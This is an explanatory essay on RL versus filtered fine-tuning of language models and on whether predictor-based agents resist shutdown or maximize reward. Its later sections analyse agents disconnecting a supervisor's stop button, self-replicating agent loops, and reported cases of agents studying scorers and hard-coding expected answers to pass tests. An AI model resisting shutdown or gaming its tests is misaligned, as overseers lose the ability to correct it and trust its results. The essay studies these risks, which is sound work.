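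Filtering fits the same scheme. If the evidence is "this solution is correct", the updated model is the starting model restricted to correct solutions. We can sample from it exactly by drawing solutions from the starting model and discarding the wrong ones. Repeated filtering also fits, because $s^n=e^{n\log s}$. In the ideal case, $n$ rounds of filtered imitation end at the same model as penalized reinforcement learning with $\log s$ as the reward and $\beta=1/n$, so each round weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

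Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Other methods that fit a target distribution work about as well but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, so the researchers attribute the penalized version's success to fitting a distribution rather than maximizing reward.

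The equation is correct, but it can be read in either direction, and how close the result is to a maximizer depends on $\beta$. In the example of the two habits, with the success rate as the reward, the better habit's share rises from 10% to 13% when $\beta=1$, to 69% when $\beta=0.1$, and to 98% when $\beta=0.05$. All three are Bayesian updates, and the last is nearly the same as choosing whatever scores best.

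The equation also describes where training would end if it ran to completion and the network could represent the target. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect in practice as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. In those cases, the starting model acts as a prior mainly because training stopped before the model had moved far from it.

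*EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR's repeated rounds often worsen calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One would expect this from sharpening, since the rounds keep raising the probability of answers the model already favours and never train it to express doubt.

### What the discarded failures would have taught

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same connection and ask how much the supervised version loses. The argument rests on the inequality $x\ge 1+\log x$. Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote the data and $\pi$ the model in training. With rewards that are never negative,

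$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\log\pi(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The left side is the expected reward, and the right side is what filtered fine-tuning maximizes, so raising the right side raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal at the start, when $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same, and the bound loosens as they diverge. If the probability of the better habit rises from 10% to 87%, its true weight rises by a factor of 8.7, but in the supervised objective the factor is only about $1+\log 8.7 \approx 3.2$.

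Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to weight each example by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the old one was. Examples that have become more likely then count for more, which brings the objective closer to the true reward. They report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, so each problem is worth over three percentage points. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares their method, with the weights limited to between 0.2 and 1.8, to its own. Their method trained about as steadily but performed worse in the end.

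This version still learns only from successes. On a hard problem the model may succeed once in 64 attempts, and the filter then throws away 63 solutions that cost just as much to generate. If failures don't affect the average direction of the gradient, it may seem odd that this matters. But that result holds only for fresh samples, and generating fresh samples after every small step is expensive. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, examine what happens when training reuses an old batch. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the naive update maximizes

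$$\sum_{\text{successes}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{\text{failures}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The first sum, over successes, has a maximum, which the model reaches by matching them, but the second, over failures, has no limit. Each time the model makes a wrong answer ten times less likely, the objective improves by the same amount, so training keeps suppressing answers the model no longer gives and eventually ruins the network. Dropping the failures, as STaR and ReST do, avoids this collapse but keeps the model close to the old one, so the developers have to sample again sooner.

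Le Roux and colleagues weight each failure by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, capped at 1. If the old model gave a wrong answer 20% of the time and the new one gives it 2% of the time, that failure counts for a tenth as much. On school mathematics problems, the naive update made an 8-billion-parameter model considerably worse, while the tapered version kept improving it. After several rounds, with some care in selecting the data, 8-billion-parameter models matched a 70-billion-parameter model.

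Imitating only successes has a similar disadvantage for web agents. Putta and colleagues write that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning, and that they largely saw the same with Agent Q.

### Reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning on checkable answers the usual way to train a *reasoning model*, a language model that writes a long chain of working before it answers. Its algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the rest of the group:

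$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 15 are correct, each gets 0.26 and the single wrong answer gets −3.87. The rarer outcome thus gets the weight of larger magnitude. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero, so here too the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

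*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that when rewards are right-or-wrong and every token of an answer gets the same weight, this update is little more than filtered fine-tuning with the wrong answers added at negative weight. The algebra is correct under the paper's assumptions, which include small steps between samples, but it does not show that the method is reinforcement learning in name only, as the title suggests. Policy-gradient methods have always weighted log-probabilities by reward, so the result could equally well show that filtered fine-tuning was reinforcement learning all along.

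In practice, GRPO differs from STaR by learning from failed answers as well as successful ones, and by sampling new answers after a few small updates instead of a full round of training. Because the samples come from the latest model, a behavior that has just become slightly more common appears more often in the next batch, where further updates can build on it. Both methods explore only by sampling answers from the model itself.

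Some developers now use filtered imitation first and then reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen. They are first fine-tuned on successful attempts in repeated rounds. Each round restarts from the same base model and adds its data to the data from earlier rounds. The agents are then trained with reinforcement learning, with the stated aim of getting past the plateau that fine-tuning reaches.

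*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) offers an explanation for why the online stage helps even though it adds no information beyond the original data. The online stage helps most where checking a solution is easier than producing one. A network can learn a fairly simple checker from few examples, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well on that checker.

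### Does the training add new abilities?

The formula suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't give a model new abilities, because a share that starts at zero stays at zero and every other share is only scaled up or down. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model without this training catches up when both get many attempts, the training has added only reliability.

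Singh and colleagues ran this test on ReST-EM. The trained model stayed ahead at every $k$ they tried, but its lead was generally largest for a single attempt. This partly fits the sceptics' prediction, but the lead at larger $k$ counts against the strictest version of their view. An even larger $k$ might have eliminated the lead.

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) take the sceptical view that reinforcement learning restores lost abilities and doesn't create new ones. They tested this with a card game in which the player has to reach 24 with four cards. They trained models with the picture cards counting as 10 and tested them with the picture cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. A Llama model's score under the changed rule peaked at 17.5% early in supervised fine-tuning, fell to 9.0% as fine-tuning continued, and recovered to 15.4% after reinforcement learning.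 The evidence is thin because it comes from one game and two models, in an unfinished draft that still contains the researchers' notes to one another. They also started reinforcement learning from a model that had already lost some of its ability, so recovery was the most likely result.

The addition experiments in STaR suggest the opposite. Before training, GPT-J got almost every sum wrong when the numbers had two or more digits. Without hints, and with no demonstrations except those in the prompt, it learned short sums, which then let it learn longer ones. A later version, trained with hints, solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had never trained on any that long. Proportional reweighting of whole solutions can't explain this. Because a network uses the same weights for every problem, training on a solution to one problem can raise the probability of a solution to another that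 sampling had never found.

Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the untrained model is allowed. No softmax output is ever exactly zero, so with enough attempts the untrained model could in principle write any solution, including the correct ten-digit sum. For practical purposes, though, a model can't produce a solution that would take it a billion attempts. If repeated training makes that solution achievable through small steps, each of which the model could just about manage, "sharpening" describes the individual steps better than the outcome.

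## Whether predicting actions weakens the case for reward-maximizing AI

The older view of AI as a reward maximizer combined three claims: developers would train it on reward, it would plan for reward, and it would act roughly like a maximizer. The first claim did not fit Gato or the early language-model agents, which learned mostly by prediction. Researchers disagree about whether the other two claims also fail.

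### A predictor has no stake in what happens next

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text that somebody has already written. If it distorted one prediction to make later tokens easier to predict, it would lose accuracy on that token and gain nothing later, because the text stays the same whatever the model outputs. Training would therefore remove this behavior. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* concludes that such models have no apparent incentive to learn to influence anything beyond a single prediction.

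Some alignment researchers call a network of this kind a *simulator*. Depending on the prompt, it continues a text as a chess player who wants to win or as that player's opponent. The player has a goal, at least in the sense that a character in a novel has one, but the network predicts the player's defeat if that is the more likely continuation.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also assumes a predictor that makes each output as accurate as possible, without trying to make later predictions easier. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. This argument gives good reason to doubt that a pretrained network plans for its own prediction score, but the network may still imitate an agent that plans, and the program carries out that agent's actions.

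*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* replies that a model's outputs can affect later training. Suppose a chatbot finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those texts. If that model has or discovers the computation that produced the explanation, training reinforces it. Training then favours outputs that spread, even though nobody has given a reward. This could happen, but slowly, and spreading widely is a different goal from making prediction easier. Reinforcement learning creates a much faster loop, because the model's own outputs determine its next update. Once developers add it, the argument from pretraining no longer applies to the finished system.

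### Goals in readable text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a more practical argument in 2023. They define a *language agent* as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. One of their examples is a simulated town whose residents record what they see and use a language model to plan each day. A resident who starts the day with the goal of running in a local election spends the day asking neighbours for votes, and anyone can find out why by reading the resident's stored goals.

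According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, language agents avoid two common failures of reinforcement learning. The first is a badly chosen reward. Researchers tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can follow the instruction to put the red brick on the blue one. The second failure is learning the wrong goal from a good reward. An agent trained with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys even when there were far more keys than chests. A language agent can work out that the surplus keys are useless.

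They also estimate how much this reduces the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI. They start from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies four probabilities:

$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx 10\%$$

If language agents cut the first and third factors to a tenth and halve the second, the result is about 0.05%. With more modest cuts it is 1.9%, almost 40 times higher. Both sets of cuts are assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument. The result depends heavily on the judgement that language agents are easier to align, and the calculation is not evidence for that judgement.

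One worry is that the language model might have goals of its own and write plans that serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the model has no information that its outputs drive an agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plan only by writing it into the agent's readable memory.

Both answers were reasonable for the agents of 2023, but they fit current ones poorly. Developers now train language models to work as agents and update their weights based on their scores. An agent's written goal may be "solve this task" while its weights contain a tendency to pass the test by any means, as in METR's trial of GPT-5.6 Sol. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated some of this, warning that developers would invest more in reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse than agents trained with it. Their case for readability has held up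 better, since investigators learned much of what they know about the 2026 incidents from the agents' written messages and reasoning.

### The shutdown game

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* argues that a predictor can score well without behaving like a maximizer. *Corrigible* means that a system does not resist correction or shutdown. In the post's example, a supervisor stops 1% of a player's Atari games at random, which sets the score to zero. The player can disconnect the supervisor's stop button at any time without penalty.

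A reward maximizer always disconnects the button, because doing so removes a 1% risk for free. A Decision Transformer instead predicts what a high-scoring player would have done. Suppose 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button, and every game that the supervisor did not stop ended with a high score. Then

$$P(\text{disconnect}\mid\text{high score})=\frac{0.01\times1}{0.01\times1+0.99\times0.99}\approx1.01\%$$

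Requesting a high score barely changes the predictor's behaviour, because nearly all the players who left the button alone scored high too. The predictor gets a high score in 99.01% of games and the maximizer in all of them. An evaluator probably could not tell the two apart from a few dozen scores, although they treat the supervisor in opposite ways.

The result changes if developers keep the high-scoring games, train on them, let the new model play, and repeat. By the formula for repeated filtering, the odds of disconnecting after $n$ rounds are

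$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^n$$

where $q$ is the share of games that the supervisor tries to stop. The table gives the share of players who disconnect the button:

| Rounds | Supervisor stops 1% | Supervisor stops 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.01% | 2.0% |
| 7 | 1.07% | 56% |
| 100 | 2.7% | nearly 100% |
| 458 | 50.2% | nearly 100% |

It takes 458 rounds for more than half of the players to disconnect the button when the supervisor rarely intervenes, but only seven when the supervisor stops half of the games. A reader of the post similarly argued that each round slightly favours players who disconnected the button, so enough rounds will teach the model to do it.

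The calculation assumes unlimited games, a network that fits them perfectly, and no link between disconnecting the button and playing well. It also assumes that no new behaviour appears, but a real network might try the button by chance or generalize from something similar.

The post draws too sharp a contrast between the predictor and "normal" reinforcement learning, which it expects to find the best policy. Under a policy gradient, disconnecting the button also has only a 1% advantage, and the first step points in the same direction as filtered imitation. If training stops early, the agent may well leave the button alone. The small amount of selection protects the supervisor in this game, and a predictor trained once undergoes very little selection.

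### How far a request can move behaviour

The post compares the effect to *quantilization*, a proposal to pick at random from the best few per cent of what a trusted policy would do, instead of taking the single best action. Bayes' rule gives conditioning a similar limit:

$$P(a\mid\text{success})\le\frac{P(a)}{P(\text{success})}$$

If half of the recorded episodes met the request, no action can become more than twice as likely, but if only one in a million did, an action can become up to a million times as likely. An ambitious request can therefore remove the protection in a single round.

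One reader suggested letting the supervisor press the button with some probability at every step. Suppose the chance is 1% and a full game has 500 steps. A player who leaves the button alone finishes 0.66% of games. If 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button at the start, they account for about 61% of the finished games. A model asked to finish the game would disconnect the button equally often, without any retraining. The reader concluded that such models seldom guard against rare threats but can learn to get past a bottleneck that stops most players.

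They also discussed asking the network for a score higher than any in the data. The reader thought a network that generalized well might infer that such a score requires disconnecting the button. The post's author expected a rare action to stay rare even if the network could predict its benefits. Bayes' rule gives no answer for scores that never occurred, and neither side had experimental evidence.

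### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A predictor can also wrongly predict the results of its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

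When the model only watches the expert, it predicts correctly. It gives each box a probability of 50%, and once the expert has chosen box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert is never wrong. When the model has to choose, it picks box 1 at random, and the program adds "box 1" to the sequence. The model then predicts the prize with certainty again, although the chance is only 50%. It has treated its own guess as evidence of what the expert knew, an error that Ortega and colleagues call *self-delusion*.

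The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an *intervention*, something imposed from outside that carries no information about its hidden causes. With $\theta$ for the position of the prize,

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac12$$

Ordinary conditioning would replace $P(\theta)$ with $P(\theta\mid a)$, which is 1 for the chosen box. The two calculations give the same result if the model's observations include everything the expert knew. In some tasks, they include enough of it that the problem hardly matters.

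Requesting a return can cause the same error, because the developer chooses the request and the model treats it as a fact about the world. In the lottery example, asking for 1 point makes the model act as though the ticket will win.

This matters for the planning claim. Suppose a player could pay a tenth of the prize's value to look inside the boxes before choosing. A competent reward maximizer would pay, because looking is worth 0.9 and guessing only 0.5. A search that ranks actions by the deluded model's predictions would value guessing at 1, so it would never pay to look. That system plans for reward but doesn't behave as a competent reward maximizer would.

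Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested whether practice removes the delusion. They trained a small transformer on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches never changed, but the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The trained model tended to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses. Training it on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had opened, cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice could not reveal the five positions that changed each game.

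Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models have the same problem when they make up a fact. If a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, the name becomes part of the text, and the model continues as though whoever wrote the text knew who the paper's author was.

### Playing as if someone worse will take over

The same paper describes a second problem, which would remain even if the model could see everything. In a three-round game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins 1 point. Starting with a heart wins 1 point half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence wins nothing.

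Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of their games, because most played a heart later. Two thirds of all winners had therefore started with a heart. A model that predicts a winner's first card starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always follow a diamond with two more diamonds. Its first move depends on how the recorded players would have continued, rather than on how it would continue itself. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

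If the developers train the model on its own winning games and repeat, the first move develops as follows:

| Rounds | Starts with a diamond | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 50% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.94 |

The first round makes the best opening less common, and only later rounds make it more common again. Douglas and colleagues prove that endless repetition leads to an optimal policy in tasks with a fixed length, a finite number of states and actions, and a win-or-lose reward at the end, as long as the first policy gives every action some chance. For the shutdown game, the theorem implies that the model will eventually always disconnect the button.

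They also trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. When it went first, it scored 0.71, with a draw counting as half a win, and this rose to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but the experiment is better evidence that this training improves play than that it makes the model coherent.

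Both problems make an agent built by prediction poor at maximizing reward, and both shrink when the agent trains on the results of its own actions. Developers have a strong commercial reason to train agents this way. Douglas and colleagues mention that developers could instead leave some of these limits in place so that a powerful model cannot carry out certain complex plans. This safeguard would be fragile if ordinary training practice removed the limits.

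### Where the maximizing may be hidden

The result of the shutdown game also depends on who the recorded players are. If they are agents that learned by reinforcement learning to disconnect the button in every game, a model that copies them will do the same. Similarly, most of Gato's control data came from agents trained on reward. A model that copies such agents can satisfy the behaviour claim without satisfying the planning claim. It may disconnect a familiar button without representing the reason for doing so, and it would then fail to disconnect one that looked different.

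*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* goes further and argues that some agents built on sequence models are utility maximizers, with the usual incentives to seek power. It also argues that these agents will probably remain weaker than general transformers because each must be trained specifically for its task. The description fits Trajectory Transformer combined with its search program, but not Gato.

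An essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argues that even a model with no wants can produce a maximizer. The model in the story predicts text and answers questions. It has no memory, no goals of its own, and room for only about ten seconds of human-like thought per call. The user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that does three things:

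1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that carries it out.
3. It runs the code.

The model produced the program because it is a good answer to the question, one a helpful expert might have suggested, and not because the model had a goal of becoming an agent. In the story the user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if they had. Some of the generated programs detect that they are badly coordinated, write better versions of the loop, keep shared records, and spread to other computers. In the title's metaphor, the tiger is the pressure towards ever better answers, and agents are only the means by which that pressure does harm.

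One reader of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that it presents an intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimizing power are not independent under any reasonable definition. The second half of the story is indeed speculative, because it assumes that a loop of short, error-prone calls will keep improving itself. The first half has held up well, since the generated program is nearly the loop that AutoGPT ran in 2023, and people now run such loops routinely.

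The story's agent pursues paperclips, so it isn't a reward maximizer in the strict sense, but that would be little comfort if the loop worked as described. The essay mainly argues against inferring that a system is harmless because its network only predicts. That inference fails because the network is only one part of the system.

### Asking for the right thing

*Conditioning Predictive Models* takes a middle position. It argues that careful use of predictors is the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from language models, but that this safety depends on what the user asks the model to predict.

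A user can specify only what the model might observe, so they can ask for a document that claims to solve a problem, but not for a true solution. In the paper, GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also named a respected research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to contain one, but nothing suggests that the claim was true.

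Requests for very impressive work carry a further danger, because the model's prediction depends on who could have produced it. Suppose the model assigns a one in a million chance that people have already solved the problem and a one in 100,000 chance that an unknown AI has. If a document contains a real solution, the odds are then ten to one that an AI wrote it. The model will mostly predict what that AI would write, and the AI might be hostile. The bound on conditioning applies here too, since requesting a rarer outcome can shift the prediction further towards something strange.

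The paper therefore recommends predicting people who do difficult work in a world without advanced AI. It also warns against using a predictor to plan directly. If a program picks the action after which a camera will show the most happy people, it may pick one that fakes the camera's image. Searching over actions brings back the wireheading problem in this way, even though the predictor's predictions are accurate.

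In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical separation with a system they call Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without acting or imitating people who act. It could estimate how likely another agent's planned action is to cause harm, so that a program could block the action if the risk is too high. This addresses the problem of the hostile author, because the system would assess whether a claim is true instead of predicting what somebody would write. Someone could still put its accurate estimates into a loop that picks actions, so the proposal also depends on how people use the system.

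### Retraining within limits

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* considers how much an imitator can practice before it loses the safety of imitation. A model that copies recordings in which people never knock over vases is unlikely to knock them over, even if the reward ignores vases. But a pure imitator has trouble finding strategies that no person has tried. Training on its own successes can help it find them, but may also gradually make broken vases or deception common in the data it imitates.

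The way developers request a high reward affects how quickly this happens, and the essay describes three options. A fixed target doesn't push the model to exceed it. A target such as the 95th percentile of past rewards rises as the model improves, but keeps the model close to its past behavior. Exponential weighting, which Kumar and colleagues derived in 2019, can make a very rewarding action likely even if it is rare in the data. The essay favors the percentile target and describes exponential weighting as the most like an optimizer.

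It also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, for example half, from the original human recordings. The shutdown game gives an idea of the effect. Let half of each round's data be the original games, in which 1% of players disconnect the button, and the other half the model's own high-scoring games. The share $p$ who disconnect then settles where

$$p=\tfrac12\cdot0.01+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

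If the supervisor stops 1% of games, $p$ stays at about 1.01%, no matter how many rounds training lasts. If the supervisor stops half of the games, $p$ levels off at 7.3% instead of approaching 100%.

The same formula applies to useful behaviour. If 1% of the recorded players knew a trick that doubled their chance of a high score, the model would end up using it only 7.3% of the time. The safeguard limits clever moves as well as resistance to the supervisor, so it would reduce performance. The essay suggests that human feedback might separate the two, because unwanted behaviour would appear slowly and people could penalize it early. In the version of the game where the supervisor stops half of all games, people would have a few rounds to notice it. The essay proposes experiments to measure how quickly such behaviour appears in practice but reports no results.

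### What reward-trained models want

*Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether even agents trained on reward will try to maximize it. Suppose a developer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and carrying it. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no update has strengthened pressing it. Turner adds that a robot that had come to value tidiness would have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it could train the robot to stop tidying.

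Turner disputes the common argument that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

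Theorems also show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. In the shutdown game, an agent that never tries the button does not learn that disconnecting it earns more reward.

The argument is persuasive for a small network that starts from random weights and learns by policy gradients. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero clearly supports Gwern's view, since its search compares moves by the predicted chance of winning. Much of this dispute is about which kind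 of algorithm advanced AI will use.

A pretrained language model can reason about its scorer before reinforcement learning begins, because it has read a great deal about rewards, tests and people who cheat on them. If such reasoning raises the score, training can strengthen it. This is another difficulty for Turner, who asks why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. He said in 2022 that the effect of pretraining still needed analysis, and conceded that varied training might favour thoughts about reward. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, its maze skills help only with mazes, but thinking about reward could help with both.

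The OpenAI agents that spent days studying a scorer in July 2026 make this concern much less hypothetical. They planned for a predicted score, which supports a version of the planning claim. The evidence that reward itself is the final goal is weaker. A model that writes the expected answers straight into its code may be trying to pass the tests because the task seems to require it. Other models might pursue a good score as a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to their weights. A collection of narrower habits that each once earned reward could also produce much of the same behaviour.

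Turner's test for a reward optimizer suggests that these motives lead to different actions only in unusual situations, such as when an honest solution would go unscored. An agent that behaves well to avoid changes to its weights may stop behaving well when it learns that training is over. The motive also affects which safeguards work. A more accurate scorer should restrain an agent that wants a high score, as long as the agent can't tamper with the scorer. It would do less to restrain an agent that cheats from habit, unless the developers also used the better scores to train the habit away.
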